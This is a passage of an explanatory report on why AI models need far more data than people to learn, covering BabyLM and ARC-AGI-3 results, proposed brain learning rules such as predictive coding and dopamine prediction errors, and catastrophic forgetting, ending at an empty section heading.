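Counting visual input reverses the comparison. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and so has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, allowing only 20% extra for the second eye because its view mostly overlaps with the first eye's. The model's 40 trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each carries four, so the child has taken in about 15 times as much information. The appropriate ratio depends on how much of what people see helps them learn to think.

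Estimates for driving span a similarly wide range. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel claims that self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, which fits his claim. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which is only 70 times as many hours, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

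### Whether larger models would need less data

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, a model 20 times as large might learn as efficiently as a person.

Patel argues that size can't make up the difference. In the loss equation introduced earlier, L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β, model size (N) and data (D) appear in separate terms, so a larger model reduces only the size term. When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, α × a / N^α equals β × b / D^β. The Chinchilla team found that α was 0.34 and β was 0.28, which makes the size term 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. That would reduce the data needed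 by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A model 20 times as large would reduce it by a factor of only about 4.5.

This limit is higher for models that developers keep small and train on extra data to make them cheap to run. With the same constants, an infinitely large model could match the smallest Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, with about 55 times less data. That would still be about 270 billion tokens, or more than 1,300 lifetimes of words. The equation describes only the type of model it was fitted to, so the calculation supports only the conclusion that present methods would not become as efficient as people just by using more parameters.

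Size may matter more for cars. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Such a small network would need a lot of data even with an excellent learning method. But Steven Byrnes, who expects a more brain-like algorithm to replace language models, points out that no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, companies would surely have used it, because it would be much easier than what they do now. The limits of a car's computer don't explain why nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm in a data centre.

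### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits training data to roughly the amount of language a child encounters. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

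*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the best results on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. The top model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do. The best model therefore comes fairly close to people on common grammar after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

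Models do much worse on the rare constructions that linguists use to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. A small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and barely beat chance at forming questions. A version trained on 50 million words failed in much the same way.

Even the stronger results understate how much training the models need. Since 2025, the organisers have allowed up to ten passes through the data, so a model in the larger track can read a billion words, or five lifetimes' worth by Patel's count. Wilcox and the other organisers (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical because training on speech to children gives no consistent advantage over training on Wikipedia,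 which they think suggests that models and children learn differently. Both conclusions fit the evidence. Models can learn most common grammar without trillions of words, but no model has reproduced everything a five-year-old does with 50 million.

Models trained on so little text learn even less about the world than about grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score for basic world knowledge in the 2026 100-million-word track was 59.54%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. The entries scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would give 37.5%. Children learn about physical objects mostly by seeing and handling them, so these scores don't show that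 a child would learn more from the same text alone.

### What could make people more efficient

Evolution may have given people a head start equivalent to a model's pre-training, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to contain the results of such training. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs take up less than a gigabyte at two bits each, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain acquires its equivalent of parameters during life. His argument is evidence against people inheriting detailed knowledge, but they could still inherit a few compact assumptions, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. These might greatly reduce the amount of experience a child needs.

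Prior knowledge clearly matters, whether inherited or learned. Dubey and colleagues (2018) asked people to play a simple platform game, then changed the graphics so that ladders, keys and dangers no longer looked familiar. When they masked the main visual cues about objects together, the time people needed to finish the game rose from under two minutes to over 20. Players who had those cues were using prior knowledge, so comparing them with a program that starts from random settings is unfair. The experiment can't show how much of that knowledge was inborn, because the players also had years of experience with real objects and other games.

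Sensory data is a weaker explanation than its volume suggests. Vision supplies most of it, yet people who have been blind from birth are just as intelligent as sighted people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. But blind children still learn by touching things and moving around, so the evidence from blindness counts against the importance of visual data, not of physical experience. BabyLM's experiments with pictures are inconclusive. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024. Only one team entered in 2025, and the organisers' ready-made image data may have limited the models' performance.

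People also choose what to pay attention to, ask questions and have their mistakes corrected, while a language model in pre-training processes whatever text comes next. BabyLM has tested several ways to make training more like human learning. Sorting text by hand from easy to hard hasn't consistently helped. Choosing material by how difficult it is for the model works better, and the method that won the 2025 language prize in the 10-million-word track trained its model on the words that were hardest for it to predict. In another track, a larger model gave feedback on the small model's writing, which Charpentier and colleagues found less effective than ordinary training on text. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of a thousand. Careful teaching can't be essential for people, since Bazin and colleagues cite research showing that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little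 speech addressed to them.

Replaying memories could let the brain learn several times from one event. Language models also benefit from repetition, but the gains diminish after about four passes over the same data. BabyLM's organisers once defended unlimited passes by comparing them to human memory, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for this assumption. If a much larger model needed a tenth as much data and repetition saved another factor of four, a 75,000-fold gap in words would still be almost 1,900-fold.

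The brain may also have a better rule for changing its connections, but nobody has established what its rule is. The rules that neuroscientists have proposed don't outperform the standard training method on today's large models. For now, "a better rule" is a label for the part of the brain's advantage that the other explanations don't account for, which may be small if prior knowledge explains most of it.

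### The cost of each added skill

A fairer comparison starts after pre-training, when the model already knows a great deal, but Patel argues that the gap remains. AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, describes each one as a week's work by an engineer to correct a single weakness in a frontier model (cited in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*).

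The fact that AI companies buy expert data is an important objection to the view that prior knowledge explains everything, but it doesn't measure how many examples models need. Companies buy the data because it improves their products, and until recently they had little reason to find out how few examples would be enough. Nobody has given people and pre-trained models the same new profession to learn and counted the examples each needed.

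Models learn slowly during training, but a trained model can learn quickly within a conversation without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, a frontier model that sees one example of an unfamiliar notation in its instructions will often use it correctly. Models need a lot of data to develop this ability. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the mechanism behind it appeared only after a model had read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 lifetimes of words. They found that BabyLM's models can't reliably learn in context.

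### One-shot concepts and unfamiliar games

A person who sees one unfamiliar vehicle, such as a Segway, can recognise others, identify its parts and imagine variations on it. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) argued that people can learn this fast because they build models of what causes what, combine parts they already know and use what they learned from earlier tasks about how to learn.

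In 2015, Lake and two colleagues published a program that treated each handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, it made errors in matching 3.3% of new drawings to them, compared with 4.5% for people. This was human-level one-shot learning, but only in a small domain, and the researchers had built the idea of strokes into the program.

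Their second example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, a well-known DeepMind program scored less than a tenth as much as a person with two hours of practice. Later programs improved greatly by learning a model of the game and using it to try out moves in advance. After about two hours of play, EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but not on Frostbite. People still beat every program in that comparison on nine games, most of which require long exploration before any reward.

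ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, makes learning from few examples central to its definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions of the test, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover both the goal and the rules. Ordinary people can solve all the games. The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the revised version of ARC Prize's launch paper. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra.

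Both scores come from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another harness, which keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories, raised its score to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the rise to 62.7% as the one the benchmark supports, since the standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows how much performance depends on retaining what the model has already worked out.

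ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than machines. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. This is strong evidence that a pre-trained model can learn some unfamiliar rules from less interaction than a typical person needs.

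The result does not show that Astra needs less data overall, because the count of actions starts after its training. It is also unclear from ARC Prize's results how much practice Astra had on similar games. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas a new job often has neither. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, anyone who thinks AI systems can't learn from few examples now has to specify what kind of learning they mean.

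### When inefficiency matters

Patel thinks AI can be commercially valuable without learning efficiently. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of their education. An AI company can spread the same cost over billions of sessions. If it spends $10 million on examples of one skill and customers use that skill a billion times, the examples cost one cent per use.

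If a rare skill, such as one firm's way of handling unusual insurance claims, is needed only 10,000 times, the same examples cost $1,000 per use. They might also be out of date before the firm finished collecting them. Sample efficiency therefore matters most in work that depends on local knowledge or keeps changing. Patel expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than now, partly because even programming involves many problems very different from anything in the training data.

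Reed thinks that better sample efficiency wouldn't help with most tasks, such as negotiating, because there are no records of the steps people take, and even a learner that needs 1,000 times fewer examples needs some. This is a good argument against expecting an AI in an isolated data centre to master every profession. It is less convincing for an AI that is already deployed in workplaces, because an efficient learner could gather the few examples it needed on the job, as a new employee does. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

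AI companies hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In a small trial of this idea, Yang and colleagues' automated research system, Qiushi Engine, planned and ran the experiments that produced the leading BabyLM entry in their comparison. Its model scored 42.25 overall, 0.45 points more than the best entry from another team. This is progress within a narrow competition, and the model still answers questions about how everyday objects behave at roughly chance level.

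## How the brain decides which connections to change

A better rule for changing connections could explain part of people's advantage in learning from few examples. Any such rule has to solve credit assignment, which means determining whether each connection should become stronger or weaker. Artificial networks use an algorithm called backpropagation to do this.

### A network of three neurons

Suppose neurons A and B each receive a signal of 1 through a connection of strength 1, so both have an activity of 1. A connects to neuron C with a strength of 2, and B connects to C with a strength of −1, so B's activity lowers C's. C's activity is therefore 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, but the right answer was 2.

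To correct C, A should become more active and B less active. But nothing at the connections into A and B indicates this, because the two neurons have the same input and the same activity. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the best-known rule for biological synapses, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*). This rule would change the connections into A and B in the same way, whatever C should have done.

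Backpropagation sends C's error backwards and multiplies it by the strength of each connection it crosses. The error is 2 − 1 = 1, so A receives 1 × 2 = 2 and B receives 1 × (−1) = −1. Each connection then changes by the product of the sending neuron's activity, the receiving neuron's error and a small learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connections into A and B go from 1 to 1.2 and 0.9, and those into C go from 2 to 2.1 and from −1 to −0.9. C's activity becomes 2.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71, much closer to 2. In a network with many layers, the algorithm repeats the multiplication at each layer, so a single backward pass gives every connection its own correction.

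### Why a brain can't easily run backpropagation

B received the right correction only because the error travelled back through a copy of the −1 connection. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths as the first, and a way to keep each pair equal as learning changed them. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

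Backpropagation also works in separate phases. The network finishes its forward calculation and stores every neuron's activity before any errors travel back, whereas a brain has to keep processing new input. Each neuron needs an exact error, positive or negative, that stays separate from its ordinary activity. Finally, the calculation uses the slope of each neuron's response, which is 1 in the example above. Biological neurons either fire a spike or don't, so this slope isn't well defined.

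Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues argued in a 2020 review that the brain might still approximate backpropagation. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has many feedback connections. These could change the activity of the neurons they reach, and the change could serve as the error. If feedback raised neuron A's activity from 1 to 1.2 and lowered neuron B's to 0.9, the synapses into A and B would only have to respond to those changes. A method called equilibrium propagation uses this idea. The network settles once freely and once with its output nudged slightly towards the right answer, and the difference between the two states determines how each connection changes.

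*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* develops the hypothesis into a model of cortical circuits that learns continuously, without separate phases. The feedback can be set weak, which gives something close to backpropagation, or strong, which moves neurons towards target activities that the synapses then learn to reproduce.

### Feedback through random connections

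Feedback alignment, an earlier proposal by Lillicrap and others, replaces the matching backward connections with fixed random ones. Suppose the backward connections to A and B both have a strength of 1. B then receives an error of 1 instead of −1, so its incoming connection changes in the wrong direction. C's activity still improves, to 2.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.32, because the connections into C change correctly. Over many corrections, the forward connections adapt until the random feedback is roughly right.

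If the brain works this way, its backward connections need not match its forward ones. Later versions, such as Weight Mirror, adjust the backward connections during training to resemble the forward ones. If the brain does this instead, neuroscientists should find a match in animals that have learned a task. Evolution might not have to specify this wiring in detail. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes work at MIT in which randomly connected units, following simple rules about when connections should change, reorganised themselves into a network that could learn from data.

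### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons signal the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. The network settles into the state with the smallest total error. Each connection then changes according to the activity of the sending neuron and the error at the receiving end, both of which are available at the connection itself. Under certain restrictive assumptions, these changes equal the ones backpropagation would make.

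Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the restrictions are a mistake. Without them, the network's activity first moves to roughly what it should be after learning, and the connections then change to make that activity permanent. Song and colleagues call this prospective configuration and think it learns better than backpropagation.

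They illustrate it with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight activates one intermediate neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and every connection has a strength of 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the intermediate neuron, which also reduces the correct prediction of the smell. With a learning rate of 0.3, the predicted sound falls from 1 to 0.49 and the predicted smell from 1 to 0.7.

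In prospective configuration, the intermediate neuron first settles at 2/3, a compromise between its input and the two observed outcomes. At that level the predicted smell is too low, so the connection to the smell neuron strengthens and the other two weaken. After the same number of corrections, the predicted sound is 0.78 and the predicted smell is 0.96. The predicted sound needs more corrections to reach zero than with backpropagation, but for each unit it falls, the predicted smell falls less than a third as much.

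Song and colleagues tested the idea against existing experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The background was blue when the force pushed one way and red when it pushed the other. The experimenters then showed the red background with the "blue" push. If people learned only about the background they saw, this trial should not have changed how they compensated on later blue trials, but it did. A small network reproduced the effect when trained with prospective configuration, because the push reactivated its neuron for the blue context, but not when trained with backpropagation.

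In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to give a reward. When a choice went unrewarded and they switched, a brain signal for expected reward rose, as though the failure of one option had raised their expectations of the other. Prospective configuration again reproduced the result, but backpropagation did not.

This is evidence that a simple circuit could produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses one. More abstract statistical models had already explained the same results. The main simulations used tiny networks with a neuron representing what participants had to infer, although Song and colleagues report that larger, general networks also reproduced the stick experiment. New experiments in which the two theories predict different neural activity would be a stronger test.

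### How well the proposed rules scale

Researchers use machine-learning tests to check whether a learning rule can solve hard problems. The usual tests, from easiest to hardest, are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories).

| Rule | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | MNIST | 95% |
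| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% |
| Predictive coding, 5-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% |
| Predictive coding, 18-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% |
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet | About a quarter of backpropagation's |
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet | 76.6%, against 77.1% for backpropagation |
| Product feedback alignment | ImageNet | 68.5–69.3%, against 69.7% for backpropagation |

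The predictive coding figures come from *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks (2026)* and the rest from Al Mubasher and Awad. The methods that do well on ImageNet are those whose feedback is close to backpropagation's. These results make weight transport look solvable, but Weight Mirror still sends errors back from the output, so the brain would need a way to carry those errors.

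Networks trained with predictive coding perform worse as they get deeper, whereas extra layers usually help networks trained with backpropagation. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding (2026)* attributes part of the difficulty to slow settling. Information about the error has to spread from layer to layer, and if the network stops settling too soon, most of the correction stays near the output. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding (2025)* describes training networks of more than ten layers on datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge. Training large language models this way is much further off.

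In a simpler image task, Song and colleagues found instead that the advantage of prospective configuration over backpropagation grew as they added layers. They measured how quickly errors fell during training and emphasised conditions that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time. Backpropagation normally averages corrections over many examples. Prospective configuration may therefore suit an animal's circumstances without being a better way to train a large model on a data centre's chips.

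Those chips also give backpropagation an advantage. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the chips are best at large, regular batches of arithmetic and handle scattered local updates poorly. Song and colleagues suggest that their method could be faster than backpropagation on analog hardware, in which the physical components settle by themselves. For now, no alternative combines backpropagation's accuracy, range of uses and scale, so AI developers have little reason to replace it unless the brain's rule turns out to need far less data.

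### Teaching signals in dendrites

Another proposal is that error signals and forward signals arrive at different parts of the neuron. Pyramidal neurons, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, receive forward signals near the cell body and feedback on distant branches called apical dendrites. If the feedback carries a teaching signal, a neuron can receive it while still processing forward signals. The theory predicts that the dendrites carry information that the cell body does not, and that the teaching signal differs between neurons according to how each affects the result.

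Testing this normally requires knowing what each neuron contributes to behaviour, which nobody does. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by deciding the contributions themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the other turned it away, so the groups had opposite effects, like A and B in the example. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the mice learned the task within a week. *Nature* published the work in February 2026.

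The researchers recorded activity near each neuron's cell body and in its distant dendrite, then calculated whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. When the error was shrinking, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the unhelpful one, and this reversed when the error was growing. The two groups showed these opposite patterns in all six mice, whereas a single teaching signal broadcast to every neuron should have produced the same pattern in both. In other mice, activating cells that inhibit the dendrites abolished the opposite patterns and disrupted learning.

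This is the most direct evidence so far that the cortex sends different teaching signals to different neurons. The signals were weak, though. A program that used the dendritic differences to predict whether a trial would succeed was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals also followed changes in the error, not the error itself, unlike those in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the activity might help with the task from moment to moment instead of changing synapses. The inhibition can't rule this out, because it lasted throughout the task and could have interfered with anything the dendrites do.

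The experiment also doesn't show how the brain works out the right signal for each neuron. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment didn't test how credit passes back through several layers, where the rival rules differ most. All of these rules must also account for how quickly animals learn. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* reports that mice using a single neuron to move a reward port improved markedly within 40 trials, or about seven minutes. Learning that fast is hard to explain with a rule that needs thousands of small corrections.

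### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Credit assignment also applies to time, since a reward may come long after the event that predicted it. Here researchers found a much closer match between a machine algorithm and the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning for machines in the 1980s, drawing partly on theories of animal learning. The learner keeps a prediction V of future reward for each situation and corrects it as soon as the next situation arrives:

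δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) becomes V(now) + αδ

Here r is the reward received, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, and α is the learning rate. The prediction error, δ, is positive when the outcome is better than expected.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. The learner predicts 0.4 when it sees the light and expects nothing after the juice. With a discount factor γ of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the prediction rises to 0.46. After many repetitions the prediction approaches 1, so the juice produces almost no error. The light comes without warning, so it now produces an error of about 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is about 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

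In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, the neurons fired at the signal that predicted the juice and not at the juice itself. If the juice failed to arrive, they paused at the moment it was due.

Even if this account is right, it solves only part of the problem. It takes r as given, though a brain needs innate drives to determine what counts as a reward. Dopamine also reaches large groups of neurons at once. Mark Harnett, who led the mouse experiment, told the McGovern Institute that "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". One remedy is for each synapse to keep a fading trace of its recent activity, so that a later signal changes only the synapses that were active. A method called e-prop combines such traces with a separate signal for each neuron. It has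 learned speech recognition and two Atari games, but Al Mubasher and Awad find that it still falls short of backpropagation.

Some neuroscientists now dispute that dopamine signals prediction errors. In a rival theory called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the brain learns by looking back from a reward for its cause. A light that came before 80% of rewards but was on at only 10% of randomly chosen moments would be a strong candidate. According to the summary in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the theory holds that dopamine conveys a causal association, and that the relevant span of time is longer when rewards are further apart.

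The theory predicts that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rarer. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* supports this and gives a formula for the learning rate:

α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

where I is the interval between rewards, dt is a time step of 0.2 seconds and α₀ is a constant, which the best fit puts at 0.00004. Rewards a minute apart give a learning rate of about 1.2%, and rewards ten minutes apart give about 11%. A tenth as many rewards would therefore teach the animal nearly as much in the same total time. Temporal-difference learning can reproduce this if α is allowed to vary, but the basic rule gives no reason why it should.

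Dopamine also sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that whether this happens depends on the time between trials. Temporal-difference models could fit this result if shorter gaps brought the discount factor γ closer to 1, but no known principle predicts that they would.

Other evidence favours prediction errors. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a signal predicted a reward, then added extra rewards. The original association weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a second signal preceded them. Qian and colleagues argued that ANCCR could not explain the difference. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two signals as alike, in which case the rewards that followed the second signal would have helped preserve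 the original association. To decide between the theories, experimenters would have to measure, before adding the extra rewards, how far animals generalise from one signal to the other.

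## Learning continually without losing old knowledge

Even a perfect rule for credit assignment would only reduce the error on the material a network is currently learning. The connections it changes may also store older knowledge, which the rule doesn't protect. A network that trains on new material can therefore lose old abilities suddenly and almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AI companies avoid it by freezing a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, before they release it. Such a model keeps what it learned in training but can't learn anything lasting from its users, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

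### Why new training overwrites old

Suppose a small network predicts whether an animal can fly from two features, feathers and song. Its output is the sum of the weights for the features the animal has. It first learns that a sparrow, which has both, can fly (an output of 1). It then learns that a penguin, which has feathers but doesn't sing, can't (an output of 0). Each correction removes the whole error by changing the weights of the features present by equal amounts.

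| Step | Feathers weight | Song weight | Output for sparrow | Output for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn sparrow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learn penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Repeat sparrow | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Repeat penguin | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After many alternations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the penguin halves the network's output for the sparrow because both animals use the weight for feathers. The network could get both animals right with weights of 0 and 1. But as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, training on a new task does nothing to preserve performance on the old one. If training alternates between the two animals, it also corrects errors on the old one.

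Giving each animal its own weights would also prevent the damage, but then the network couldn't use what it learned about sparrows to learn about finches. Freezing the weights after the first lesson would preserve what the network learned about sparrows but stop it from learning about penguins. Researchers have called this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma since the 1980s.

### Measured cases in language models

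Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. When training could change every weight, its score on a test of other facts fell by 89%.

A second experiment tested whether a model retains the new facts it is taught. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Some questions required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model, after the twentieth fact, correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. When they used 24 varied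 examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%.

Teaching later facts with varied examples improved retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, whereas varying the examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. This suggests that narrow, repetitive training causes much of the forgetting.

Forgetting is partly a failure to use knowledge that is still stored in the weights. Training on a fact raises the probability the model assigns to a statement of that fact. Among facts that the model could no longer answer any question about, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

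*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the part of a model that scores each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in scores for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so the fix has to be applied during training.

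### Complementary learning systems

People forget too, but learning a new route to work doesn't erase the old one. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, can store an event after one experience. It uses a small and fairly distinct set of neurons for each event, so new memories hardly disturb old ones. The neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which allow it to generalise.

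According to the theory, the hippocampus reactivates stored events during rest and sleep, and each replay changes the cortex slightly. Because the replays mix with other experience, the cortex can absorb new knowledge without losing the old. McClelland and his colleagues demonstrated the benefit of mixing with an artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals. Training it only on a new example, the penguin, damaged its knowledge of other animals, but mixing the penguin with the earlier examples did little harm.

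The theory also fits the effects of brain damage. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, although he still remembered much of his earlier life. People with this kind of damage often lose memories from the preceding months or years but keep older ones, as we would expect if the cortex had already absorbed the older memories.

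Direct evidence of replay comes from rats. Wilson and McNaughton reported in 1994 that hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009, Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the brief bursts of hippocampal activity during which replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. These bursts therefore help with learning, but the experiment didn't show that they transfer particular memories to the cortex.

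### What neuroscientists don't know about consolidation

A brain can't replay everything, so it must somehow select which memories to keep. Reward has some influence. In 2024, György Buzsáki's group at New York University found that mice had bursts of hippocampal activity when they paused for a reward in a maze, and that the patterns in these bursts tended to return during later sleep. The bursts may mark an experience for storage, but this doesn't explain how the brain chooses which experiences to mark. Frequency and reward can't fully explain the choice, because David Redish's group reported in 2010 that rats also replay parts of a maze they have rarely visited, and even routes they have never taken.

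Neuroscientists understand even less about how separate episodes become general knowledge. The 1995 theory relies on gradual averaging. If a child's memories of many dogs each change the same cortical connections a little, what the dogs have in common builds up and the details cancel out. But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food lay at which place in an arena, then added new pairs. The rats learned these in one trial, and still remembered them after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland later showed that his kind of network also learns quickly when new information fits what it has already learned.

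Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that vividly recalling an event still requires the hippocampus, however old the memory is. In 2023, Weinan Sun and colleagues proposed that the brain transfers to the neocortex only what would improve its predictions in new situations, and leaves accidental details behind. This would explain why some memories move and others stay, but nobody has identified the circuit that selects what to transfer. The theory of complementary learning systems is thus a well-supported outline of how the brain divides the work of learning, but engineers can't yet copy the process because the rules for selecting and generalising are unknown.

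### Rehearsing the old data

The closest artificial equivalent of replay is to mix old training data with the new. It works, but the amount of training required grows as the model learns more. If a model learned one day's worth of material every day and rehearsed everything so far each time, 100 days would require 5,050 days' worth of training. Developers can rehearse a sample instead, but then they need a good way to choose it, as the brain does. Lin and colleagues add that models now go through many rounds of training, and what they learn in each round needs protecting. Companies that adapt someone else's model often don't have its original training data.

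### Long contexts and written notes

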